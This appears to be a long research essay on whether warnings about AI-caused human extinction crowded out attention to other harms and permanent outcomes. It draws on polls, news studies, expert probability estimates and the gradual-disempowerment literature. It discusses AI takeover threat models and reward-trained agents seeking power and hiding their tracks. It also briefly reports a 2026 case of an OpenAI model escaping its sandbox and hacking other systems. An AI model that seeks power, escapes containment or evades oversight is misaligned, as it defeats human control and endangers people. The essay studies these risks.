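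Participants thought existential risks were less likely than immediate harms but rated their impact about the same. The impact ratings are strange, because anyone who pictured the death of every human should have rated it far above misinformation. Perhaps many participants rated every impact highly, or perhaps they pictured something milder than extinction.

### Laws, grants and searches in 2023

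The actions of legislators and funders in 2023 provide a rougher test, but one closer to what the critics feared. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued at the end of October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned that playing down existing harms shifts resources and legislative attention, but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Between June and November, members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on subjects including privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

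The AI Safety Summit in Britain fits the critics' argument better. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and one covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international and national processes were the best place to deal with bias and misinformation. This division of labour was reasonable, but it meant that the most prominent international meeting on AI that year gave present harms a minor place.

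Foundations kept funding groups that work on present harms. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year as its 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. On 1 November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on similar problems. But large grants take months to arrange, so foundations may have decided on some of these before extinction became a big story.

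Google searches show a similar pattern. After the burst of interest in existential risk in spring 2023, searches for "algorithmic bias" were half a standard deviation higher than in the months between ChatGPT's launch and the burst, and searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher. In a simple statistical model that controls for general interest in AI, more searches about existential risk are associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League. Most of the other effects are too small to distinguish from zero. Such a model can easily be misleading, because a single news event can drive several kinds of search at once, and most searches about copyright have nothing to do with AI.

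None of this shows what would have happened without the extinction statement. Interest in AI was growing so fast that present harms could have gained attention and still received less than they otherwise would have. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 20 of them discuss biased hiring software. The next year they print 3,000, and 30 discuss it. Coverage of biased hiring software has risen by half, but its share has fallen from 2% to 1%. Whether that counts as crowding out depends on whether attention is measured by the number of articles or by their share. But people who made the stronger versions of the distraction argument predicted that present harms would fade from view, and that had not happened by the end of 2023.

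### What newspapers wrote about

Extinction was a small part of the news about AI's dangers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, listed the negative effects each article described, and 16,312 articles had at least one. About half of these (50.6%) mentioned societal risks, chiefly economic harm and deception. About a third (32.9%) mentioned risks to legal rights, such as privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risk. That figure was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%), and reached 9.0% in Europe.

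These numbers are evidence against the claim that extinction pushed present harms out of the newspapers. They can't settle the claim about non-extinction outcomes, because the category of existential risk covers "the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of human civilization". Allaham and his co-authors also included articles about losing control of AI in that category. The 7.2% could therefore include articles about people surviving but no longer running the world, as well as articles about everyone dying.

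The instructions to GPT-4o, as printed in the paper, define existential threats in terms of unequal access to AI, apparently because of a copying mistake. The model seems to have relied on the category's label instead. It found 95% of the existential risks that two of the researchers had identified by hand, but about a quarter of what it put in the category did not belong there.

The hand-sorted sample is small but more useful for the question of dystopia. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 descriptions of harm into 31 categories. They put 38 under existential risk, 22 under the concentration of power and AI resources in a few hands, and 15 under authoritarian use of AI by governments. Most of the 37 descriptions in the last two categories were probably not about anything permanent. The category for concentrated power also includes effects on business competition, and an article about police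 cameras is not necessarily about permanent tyranny. But journalists wrote about developments that could contribute to a lasting dystopia about as often as they wrote about extinction, and they rarely wrote about either.

Neither of these smaller categories appears separately in the large-scale results. Allaham and colleagues left out concentrated power because GPT-4o recognised only 27% of the cases, and they merged authoritarian use into societal risks. The main figures therefore have a bar for existential risk but none for oppression, regardless of how much newspapers wrote about it.

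In another count that year, the same three researchers sorted harms described in 12,385 news articles from six countries into the seven broad domains of a list compiled at MIT (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos 2025, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*). The domain that includes loss of human agency appeared in the fewest articles, 9.3%. That domain also includes overreliance on AI and unsafe use, so the figure is at best an upper limit on how often journalists wrote about people losing their influence over society.

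Podcasts may differ from newspapers. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) extracted 1,943 conclusions about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many guests are technologists. Of these, 209 were about existential risk, 120 about jobs and 98 about human relationships. People who learned about AI from such interviews would have heard more about existential risk than about jobs, while most newspaper readers would have found the opposite. The paper does not separate extinction from other permanent outcomes either. It uses "S-risk" to mean harm to social relationships, whereas writers on existential risk normally use the term for futures with suffering on an enormous scale.

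To tell whether extinction crowded out other concerns, researchers would need monthly counts of how often each outcome was mentioned before and after 30 May 2023. No published study of news, parliamentary debates or search traffic appears to provide them. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) comes closest, comparing news from the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Warnings became much more common, as did unexplained mentions of "AI risks" and "AI dangers". Nearly all of this coverage came before the extinction statement. It suggests that in early 2023 the press was becoming vaguer about AI's dangers rather than focusing on fewer of them.

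### Could anything have been displaced?

Talk of extinction did not crowd out permanent stagnation, because stagnation had no public attention to lose. Even writers on existential risk had neglected it, and none of the eight prominent warnings of 2023 mentioned it. At most, the Center for AI Safety passed up a chance to introduce it to the public, which is a real loss but a different one from crowding it out.

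People already knew about the idea of AI-assisted oppression from novels and reports about surveillance, so the focus on extinction could have drawn attention away from it. No study shows that this happened, and the BBC's report on the statement even gave the idea some publicity.

Loss of control is the concern that extinction most plausibly crowded out. The pause letter had put it in front of newspaper readers, but the extinction statement, which replaced the letter in the headlines, did not mention it. Yet more than two years later, many people still seemed to see loss of control as separate from extinction. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. In it, 53% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans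 to control. At least 10% of the sample must therefore have expected a loss of control without expecting AI to destroy humanity, though they may not have thought the loss would be permanent or even very bad.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't fill this gap. The two researchers asked participants about existential risks, immediate harms and benefits, but not separately about permanent dictatorship or a gradual loss of human influence. We also can't assume that concern about these outcomes would persist as concern about immediate harms did. Many people know somebody who has lost a job or received a fraudulent message, so five headlines about existential risks are unlikely to make them forget those harms. They could much more easily forget an outcome they had read about only once.

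Extinction and dystopia are also more alike than extinction and biased hiring software, so concern about extinction could either crowd out concern about dystopia or increase it. Someone who can keep only one terrible AI future in mind may think of the most vivid one and ignore the rest. But a person who accepts that AI might escape human control has already accepted the main premise of several other disasters. Hoes and Gilardi found that answers about existential and immediate risks formed two distinct groups. Repeating their experiment with questions about a permanent dictatorship could show which group those answers joined, and whether headlines about extinction raised or lowered concern about dictatorship.

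### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation post on X on 8 September 2026 set off the online panic about extinction. Coxon, 27, was leaving the industry after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, accusing both of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

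Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon's argument was narrower than the title suggests. Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, not that it was fake. He said that researchers saw the hazards but carried on because they expected a rival to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not be making such decisions alone.

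Evan Hubinger backed him the next day, giving his own estimate of the odds and writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. According to Axios, his post came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and many people took it for either a public-relations blunder or deliberate fear marketing.

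Axios reported the researchers' estimates as something that would be new to millions of people. Yet Lazar and his co-authors had called 2023 "the year extinction risk from AI went mainstream". They had good reason to, since the subject had reached leading newspapers, the British prime minister's office and a White House document. It had become mainstream among people who follow politics and technology closely, a much smaller group than the public.

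Even so, many ordinary people were already worried before 2026 that AI might end humanity. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this in 2023. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%. Eleven months before Coxon resigned, the Yahoo survey found that a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity.

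Many people seem not to have known that the builders of AI also feared extinction and had estimated its probability. If millions were surprised to learn of these fears in 2026, the Center for AI Safety had succeeded with journalists, officials and other researchers but had made little lasting impression on the wider public. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that campaigns centred on existential risk "have not produced sustained mobilization".

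However, the surprise is imperfect evidence. One person can account for many of the 110 million views of Coxon's post, and nobody surveyed the readers about what they already knew. AI had also become far more capable since 2023, so people may have heard the earlier warning, thought it fanciful, and taken it seriously only once AI could do much of a researcher's work.

The episode makes it less likely that the extinction statement crowded out other outcomes in the general public's thinking, because most people did not remember the message. It is more likely to have done so among the journalists, officials and funders who followed the debate in 2023, but there is very little evidence about how they think of non-extinction outcomes.

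Not all the warnings of September 2026 were about extinction, either. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, wrote that without better alignment he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence, and that "most people could die" as a result. If some people survived under machines they could never again control, that would be a very bad outcome other than extinction. Axios quoted him in an article with "extinction" in its headline. The article explained that "doom" covers several routes to catastrophe, but it listed only attacks by people with powerful AI and machines slipping out of control. It did not mention a government using AI to stay in power forever.

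Axios also noted that Americans had been souring on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres long before extinction became a mainstream subject. Those worries grew during the same three years when extinction was supposedly crowding them out, and they persisted through the panic. Later that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, but were also concerned about jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said that people were nevertheless "much more worried" about other people using AI to do harm.

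## How much of the danger lies outside extinction?

How much a warning about extinction leaves out depends on how likely the other permanent disasters are. Few people have published separate estimates for extinction and these other disasters. Most give a single figure, their p(doom), for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. As Axios explained in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), some people use "doom" to mean only human extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation, so two people with the same p(doom) may have different outcomes in mind.

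### Christiano's estimates

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, did separate them in April 2023, a few weeks before the extinction statement. People often asked him how likely a really bad outcome from AI was, and his answer depended on what they meant by "bad". He distinguished dying from having a bad future, and thought there was a good chance of bad futures in which people survive. He gave three main probabilities:

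- 22% that AI takes over, meaning that AI systems govern the world and people have failed to build ones that share their values or care a lot about helping them;
- 20% that most humans die within ten years of somebody building powerful AI, by which he meant AI that makes human labour obsolete;
- 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years.

These figures can't be added together, because the events overlap. A takeover that soon kills most people counts towards all three. But Christiano also gave figures for some of the parts, and with those we can divide the 46% into pieces that don't overlap:

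| | Most people die within ten years | Most people survive the ten years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 11% | 11% | 22% |
| Mass death without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% | – | 9% |
| Other irreversible mistakes | – | 15% | 15% |
| Total | 20% | 26% | 46% |

Mass death makes up 20 of the 46 points, or 43%. The rest covers takeovers that leave most people alive for at least ten years, and mistakes that involve neither takeover nor mass death. Christiano's examples of such mistakes were people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia and making unwise commitments.

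Extinction's share is probably lower than 43%. Christiano told a reader that by "most" he meant more than half, and the death of half of humanity is not extinction. If everyone died in 70% of the cases where most people did (a figure chosen only for illustration), extinction would account for 14 percentage points, or 30% of the total. Takeovers that killed people more than ten years later would raise extinction's share.

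These numbers are rough. Christiano told readers to treat his as having "0.5 significant figures", and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% the next. Only one figure, a 15% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over, had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. He had thought about the rest, including the separate 15% for other irreversible mistakes, only "in passing". Halving that guess would raise mass death's share from 43% to 52%.

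The outcomes also differ in how bad they are. Christiano wrote that a takeover might not even lead to an objectively terrible future, although he expected it to be pretty bad on average. If the outcomes that most people survive were on average half as bad as those in which most people die, they would still account for about two fifths of the expected harm. Mass death would account for 90% of the expected harm only if the other outcomes were less than a tenth as bad.

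### His warnings in 2026

By September 2026 Christiano thought the danger was much closer. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) put the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These are estimates of the risk of losing control rather than of death. He said most people "could" die after such a loss, which is consistent with his 2023 estimates, in which half of the takeover risk involved most people dying within ten years.

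He made the same distinction in Toronto that November, when he gave the Hinton Lectures, a series organised by Geoffrey Hinton. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he described a takeover as one in which AI systems "call the shots" and neither an ordinary person nor Donald Trump could stop them. He thought it "reasonably likely" that many people would die during the transition, or soon afterwards if they couldn't keep the environment habitable. He said a takeover would more or less end human self-determination even if people lived.

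The headlines were about death. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quoted Christiano's remark that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That could be true even if the probability were well below 50%, because an AI accident would only have to be more likely than any other single cause, such as heart disease or cancer. The line under the headline of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", is a stronger claim. Christiano had said that a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip" if developers went as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow them down.

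He gave other numbers that month for other events. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year looked more like 10% than 1%. *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "maybe 20 percent" chance that within a year people can't live normally because they are dead or enslaved, or because of collateral damage. The 20% is for a much broader event than the 4%, so the two numbers don't show that his estimate of a single risk rose fivefold in two months, though he may have become more worried. He does not appear to have published a new breakdown like the one from 2023.

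### A survey question that joins two outcomes

The best-known survey of AI researchers can't show how much of the risk they attribute to extinction alone. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the survey, which was conducted in autumn 2023 and covered 2,778 people who had recently published in one of six leading AI journals or conferences. Nearly all of them answered one of three questions, each about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and nobody saw more than one.

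| What might cause the outcome | Respondents | Mean estimate | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Suppose two researchers both answer 10%. One thinks there is a 9% chance that AI kills everyone and a 1% chance that it permanently disempowers people who survive. The other thinks extinction has a 1% chance and disempowerment 9%. Their answers are identical because the question measures only the sum of the two probabilities, so an answer of 10% doesn't show how likely a researcher thinks each outcome is.

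Respondents must also judge what counts as "similarly" severe. Two researchers may both expect machines to run the world while people live in comfort, but only one may think that is about as severe as extinction. Only she would include it in her answer, so the two could give very different numbers even with identical expectations.

Grace and colleagues report these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?", which omits the part of the question about disempowerment. They also asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform humans at every task, giving extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. The median for such outcomes was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. They therefore suggest that most people who expected something extremely bad may have had extinction or similarly severe disempowerment in mind. That is plausible, but it still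 doesn't show which of the two those people meant.

The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so it can't be more likely than AI advances causing a disaster by any means. Yet the people who answered the narrower question gave a mean estimate three points higher, a gap that chance can't easily explain. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold, depending on how researchers asked. Splitting the question would help, but the answers would still depend heavily on the wording.

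The survey separately covered one possible ingredient of lasting dystopia, authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. When asked about the next thirty years, 73% of respondents thought this deserved substantial or extreme concern. But they may have been concerned because they thought it was likely or because they thought it would be terrible, and the question did not cover whether the rulers would stay in power forever.

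No large survey of AI researchers appears to have asked about extinction and permanent disempowerment separately since then. One much smaller survey also asked about the two together, and some of its respondents objected that permanent disempowerment need not be an existential catastrophe if human values are preserved. The YouGov poll of October 2025 separated destruction from loss of control, but it surveyed the American public.

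### Forecasts of extinction and of lesser disasters

Forecasters prefer questions that can eventually be settled, so dystopia is an awkward subject for them. The Forecasting Research Institute faced this difficulty in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The study brought together 22 experts and generalist forecasters, some "concerned" and others sceptical about the risk that AI poses to humanity over the next century, to find out why they disagreed.

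The researchers had wanted to define existential catastrophe much as Toby Ord does, as extinction, unrecoverable collapse or unrecoverable dystopia. They interviewed experts but couldn't find a satisfactory way to decide whether an unrecoverable dystopia had occurred, so they kept only extinction and collapse. Their concerned advisers thought these two covered enough of the danger. One reader of the results was less sure, because a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove would probably not cause economic collapse or leave only a tiny human population.

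Under the narrower definition, the median forecast was about 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics. The institute also asked about a somewhat less extreme outcome, for which the medians were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' median was about eight times as high for this outcome, and the concerned group's was about 1.6 times as high.

The two groups gave much closer estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being within the next thousand years. The medians were 40% for the concerned and 30% for the sceptics. This question covered a much longer period as well as more outcomes, so we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the broader definition.

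Individuals also differ widely in how much of their p(doom) is extinction. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has put his p(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more. A LessWrong commenter who found that implausible gave 60% for doom and 10% for extinction by 2050.

| Forecaster | Broader outcome | Narrower outcome | Narrower as a share of broader |
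|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | Irreversibly bad future, 46% | Most people die, 20% | 43% |
| Concerned participants | Less extreme outcome, 32% | Extinction or collapse, about 20% | About 63% |
| Sceptical participants | Less extreme outcome, 1% | Extinction or collapse, 0.12% | 12% |
| Buterin | Doom, about 12% | Extinction by 2050, at least 9% | At least 75% |
| LessWrong commenter | Doom, 60% | Extinction by 2050, 10% | 17% |

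The shares in the last column are only roughly comparable because the definitions vary by row. Each of the two groups' shares is also based on two medians, which together may not match any one person's view, and the two estimates for 2050 leave out extinction after that year. Still, four of the five shares are below two thirds. All these forecasters except Buterin see a substantial part of the danger outside the narrower outcome, and the sceptics see most of the danger outside it.

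Other forecasts use thresholds far below extinction. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of experts forecast whether AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. That threshold includes disasters from which humanity could recover and excludes a bloodless takeover. The panel also forecast democratic backsliding in the ten largest economies, which is closer to dystopia, but democracies can recover too. The University of Queensland (2026) reported in June that experts thought 18 of 24 risks from AI were more than 10% likely to cause catastrophe if nobody acted over the next five years. The study defined catastrophe as over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights, so a single cyberattack could qualify if its losses were large enough.

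Even forecasters sometimes confuse extinction with other bad outcomes. Dario Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gave this as a 25% chance of human extinction. The post contrasts it with the expert panel's estimates for an AI-related catastrophe, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. Amodei may well be more worried than the panel, but his estimate and the panel's are for different events.

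### Defining the outcomes separately

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, proposed definitions that keep three outcomes apart:

- *Human extinction*: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- *Irreversible civilisational collapse*: people may survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- *Permanent human disempowerment*: humanity has lost meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, along with any realistic way of regaining it. People might still be numerous and prosperous.

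Each of these events has its own probability, and more than one can happen. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction 10%, collapse 15% and disempowerment 25%. If every extinction or collapse also involves disempowerment, the chance of at least one of the three is 25%. If no two can happen together, it is 50%. If they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75, or about 57%, so the chance of at least one is about 43%. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against multiplying in this way, since nothing guarantees independence. Extinction, for example, also ends human influence.

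They also separate outcomes that involve a civilisation-scale catastrophe from those that don't. If C is such a catastrophe and X is any of the three permanent outcomes, then

P(X) = P(C) × P(X | C) + P(X and not C).

The last term includes gradual disempowerment, which need not involve any single disaster. A forecast of mass deaths can help us estimate P(C), but not this term.

The three outcomes need different evidence. Anyone who argues that AI could cause extinction has to explain how it would reach every scattered population, including people who depend little on modern infrastructure. A claim of permanent disempowerment requires an explanation of why people could never regain their influence. Showing that they had not regained it by a particular date would not prove permanence, which helps explain why forecasters find it so hard to write a forecasting question about dystopia.

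Sienicki and Sienicki don't specify how influence must be distributed for humanity to count as having it, so their definitions may not cover a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power forever, which would leave a few people with enormous influence. Their definitions might also exclude Bostrom's permanent stagnation, if civilisation levelled off without collapsing. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities of their own.

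Survey researchers could still use a version of this scheme by asking people to divide 100% among extinction, permanent collapse with survivors, permanent rule by machines, permanent rule by a few people, and everything else. Grace and colleagues have already had AI researchers divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, so the format is practical.

### Would a takeover kill everyone?

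The largest disagreement about these numbers is over what happens to people after they lose control to AI. If takeover nearly always ends in death, a warning about extinction also covers takeover.

Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, go further than the extinction statement. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote it and write that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". MIRI's president, Nate Soares, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect", much the same reason Yudkowsky had given in TIME. People need land, energy and a breathable atmosphere, and a machine with other uses for them would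 have no reason to leave enough.

Christiano replied in 2023 that even a slight concern for people could be enough for the machines to spare them, because doing so might take very few resources. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilisation of machines able to spread through the solar system could leave the planet alone and lose almost nothing. The concern might come from some ordinary morality the machines had picked up, or be one part of a complicated and messy set of values. Christiano also thought the world was fairly robust against extinction but not against takeover, since nothing would push events back on course after a takeover.

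But even if the machines would give up little by sparing people, they may not do so if they place no value on people. They would also give up more at the start, when the Earth was all they had and people might still resist or build a rival AI. Christiano himself allowed for this in 2026 when he warned about deaths during the transition. Some researchers hold an intermediate view, that a takeover would probably not kill everyone but could easily kill billions.

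Today's AI systems provide some evidence of how more capable ones would treat humans, though people disagree about how much. When Patel (2026) hosted Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil in November for *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, one important disagreement was over how well humans would be treated by AI systems that vastly outnumber and outthink them. They also disagreed about how relevant it is that current systems mostly seem nice. If that niceness lasts as AI becomes more capable, a takeover is less likely, and people are more likely to survive one. However, Christiano warns that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which may motivate the agents to seek power and cover their tracks. An agent trained this way might seem nice only because niceness is rewarded.

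Christiano's 2023 table shows how much depends on this dispute. If every takeover killed everyone, extinction would make up 31 of the 46 percentage points, or about two thirds. If none did, it would make up 9, or about a fifth. Both figures assume that his other cases of mass death are also extinction. The 15 points for other irreversible mistakes are not extinction in either case. Soares and his colleagues would probably consider that remainder small, because they put the chance of a takeover far above Christiano's 22%.

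## What is lost when the other outcomes drop out?

A public warning can serve people badly even if it doesn't reduce news coverage of other risks. Someone who has heard only about extinction may watch for the wrong signs, underrate other dangers, or accept a remedy that makes a different disaster more likely. Lawmakers may write rules that cover only sudden harm.

### Disasters without a date

If an AI killed everyone, it would do so at a particular time. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains how people could lose their influence over society without any such moment. One of its six authors is David Krueger, who says he started the extinction statement.

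"Gradual Disempowerment" begins by explaining why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. Part of the reason is explicit control, since people vote and choose what to buy. The rest is what the paper calls implicit alignment. Large institutions have to look after people to some extent because they can't function without them. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. No law guarantees this protection, so it can disappear without any change in the law.

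For a government, the process might go like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper and better. Wages become a smaller part of the economy.
2. The government now gets most of its revenue from companies that run AI, and little from taxes on people's pay. It has less reason to keep people educated, healthy and productive.
3. The civil service, the police and the army also replace staff with AI. The government no longer depends on thousands of people being willing to carry out its orders.
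4. Elections may continue, but ignoring them has become less risky. Workers can't put pressure on the government by going on strike, and there are few soldiers left who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

This scenario could happen without an AI rebellion and without anyone wanting it. Many of the steps would be popular because they make goods cheaper and public services faster. Culture could change in a similar way as AI systems produce more of what people read and watch. The changes reinforce one another, since economic power influences politics and culture, which also influence the economy.

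Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. People are relatively disempowered if their share of power shrinks, even if they live longer and grow richer, and absolutely disempowered if they can no longer secure what they need. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a path to absolute disempowerment in which AI displaces people from paid work until they can't afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could plausibly end in extinction.

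A simple calculation shows why people might never find a good moment to raise the alarm. Suppose that humanity could certainly regain control today, and that its chance of being able to do so falls by a twentieth every year. After 14 years the chance is below half, and after 45 years it is below 10%. No single year looks much worse than the one before. (The rate is invented, and a real decline would be less smooth.)

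Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different kind of slow disaster. In what she calls "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions weaken society over many years until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She contrasts this with the usual "decisive" picture, in which an abrupt, large-scale event kills everyone or ruins humanity's prospects. As an example of the usual picture, she quotes Toby Ord, who defined a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events".

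Her main example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible, while governments of every kind watch their citizens closely. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust one another fail to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

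This disaster can be dated to the cyberattack, which survivors would blame. But that date is misleading, because a healthier society might have recovered from the attack within weeks. The paper on gradual disempowerment describes a disaster that needs no such trigger.

A warning about extinction does little to help people notice either process, because it directs attention to weapons, rogue machines and deaths. Gradual disempowerment could happen even while death rates fall. Someone looking for it would instead track what share of national income goes to wages, how much government revenue still comes from ordinary people's work, and how many important decisions people could realistically reverse.

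Krueger can reply that the word "extinction" already covers the slow path if that path ends in everyone's death. He wrote in January 2026 that extinction could come quickly through a rogue AI or "more gradually". That is a fair point about the final outcome, but someone who knows only the outcome won't necessarily recognise the early stages of the slow path.

A more interesting reply is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both accounts for depicting societies that slide towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". He argues that they include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow the process, such as organised protest. Many past trends reversed because people objected to them. He somewhat overstates his case against Kasirzadeh, who expects citizens to resist surveillance, though she thinks governments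 might respond by increasing it.

Resistance makes gradual disempowerment less likely. But Jedlička also stresses that people respond to what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. His example is a bank that fails because its customers expect it to and all withdraw their money. If resistance depends on how people interpret what AI is doing to them, then what experts tell them to look for matters. Jedlička's argument is therefore a reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment itself and more about warnings that leave it out.

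The public does not depend entirely on expert statements, though. Americans had turned against AI over jobs and electricity bills without needing an explanation of gradual disempowerment.

### Extinction as the measure of seriousness

Nello Cristianini, a professor of AI at the University of Bath, also objected in his reply to the extinction statement that people may come to judge other dangers by whether they could kill everyone. A permanent dictatorship would not seem very serious by that measure, and neither would gradual disempowerment, except perhaps in its last stage.

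Geoffrey Hinton, the first signatory, made this kind of distinction in a CNN interview cited by Kasirzadeh, which he gave after leaving Google in 2023. He contrasted his concerns with those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for her work on bias in AI, and did not consider hers "existentially serious". Hinton had reached that view through his own thinking about AI, so the statement's wording can't explain it.

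Even a critic of the focus on cataclysm used it as a yardstick. *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 Scientific American article by a researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, argued that fantastic fears were obscuring a subtler loss. It said that if people leave hiring, lending and even their choice of films to algorithms, they will gradually become worse at making judgements, and humanity will end up "not dead but diminished". Yet the article also called deepfakes, fraud and biased lending "hardly cataclysmic", and ranked AI below COVID-19, which had killed almost 7 million people, and the atomic bombs dropped on Japan, which had probably killed more than 200,000.

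The author was also sure that AI was far from being able to form plans and carry them out. That now looks wrong, because in 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and hacked others.

Governments can't work on everything at once, so they can reasonably rank dangers by severity. A health ministry that puts a deadly epidemic ahead of back pain isn't claiming that back pain doesn't matter. The problem is using a single measure that doesn't suit some of the dangers. If officials count only deaths, they will rank a permanent tyranny that kills few people below a bad flu season.

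There is also little evidence that the public thinks this way. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms, which they would be unlikely to do if they measured everything against extinction. The objection probably applies better to researchers, funders and officials, who have to set priorities and defend them.

Kasirzadeh connects the two kinds of danger by arguing that manipulation, job losses and surveillance can add up to an existential catastrophe. If so, it is wrong to treat them as a separate and lesser category. This argument could persuade people who work only on existential risk to take present harms more seriously. But it doesn't answer Deborah Raji, who had asked why anything needed "extinction status" to be important. If a biased algorithm refuses somebody a loan, that is unjust whether or not it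 also weakens civilisation.

### Remedies that create other dangers

A government that feared only extinction might choose a remedy, such as strict central control of AI, that could make another permanent disaster more likely. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for controls like those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring, strict rules for developers and coordinated emergency plans. She thinks accumulative risks call for many separate bodies that each watch one part of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for problems that could spread between banks.

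The single multinational laboratory that Miotti and Wasil proposed might well make a rogue AI less likely, but it would also have AI far more powerful than anyone else's. If the governments in charge of it stopped answering to their citizens, opponents would find them very hard to remove. The warning by Lazar and colleagues about people who use technology to gain power applies to international inspectors as well as company heads.

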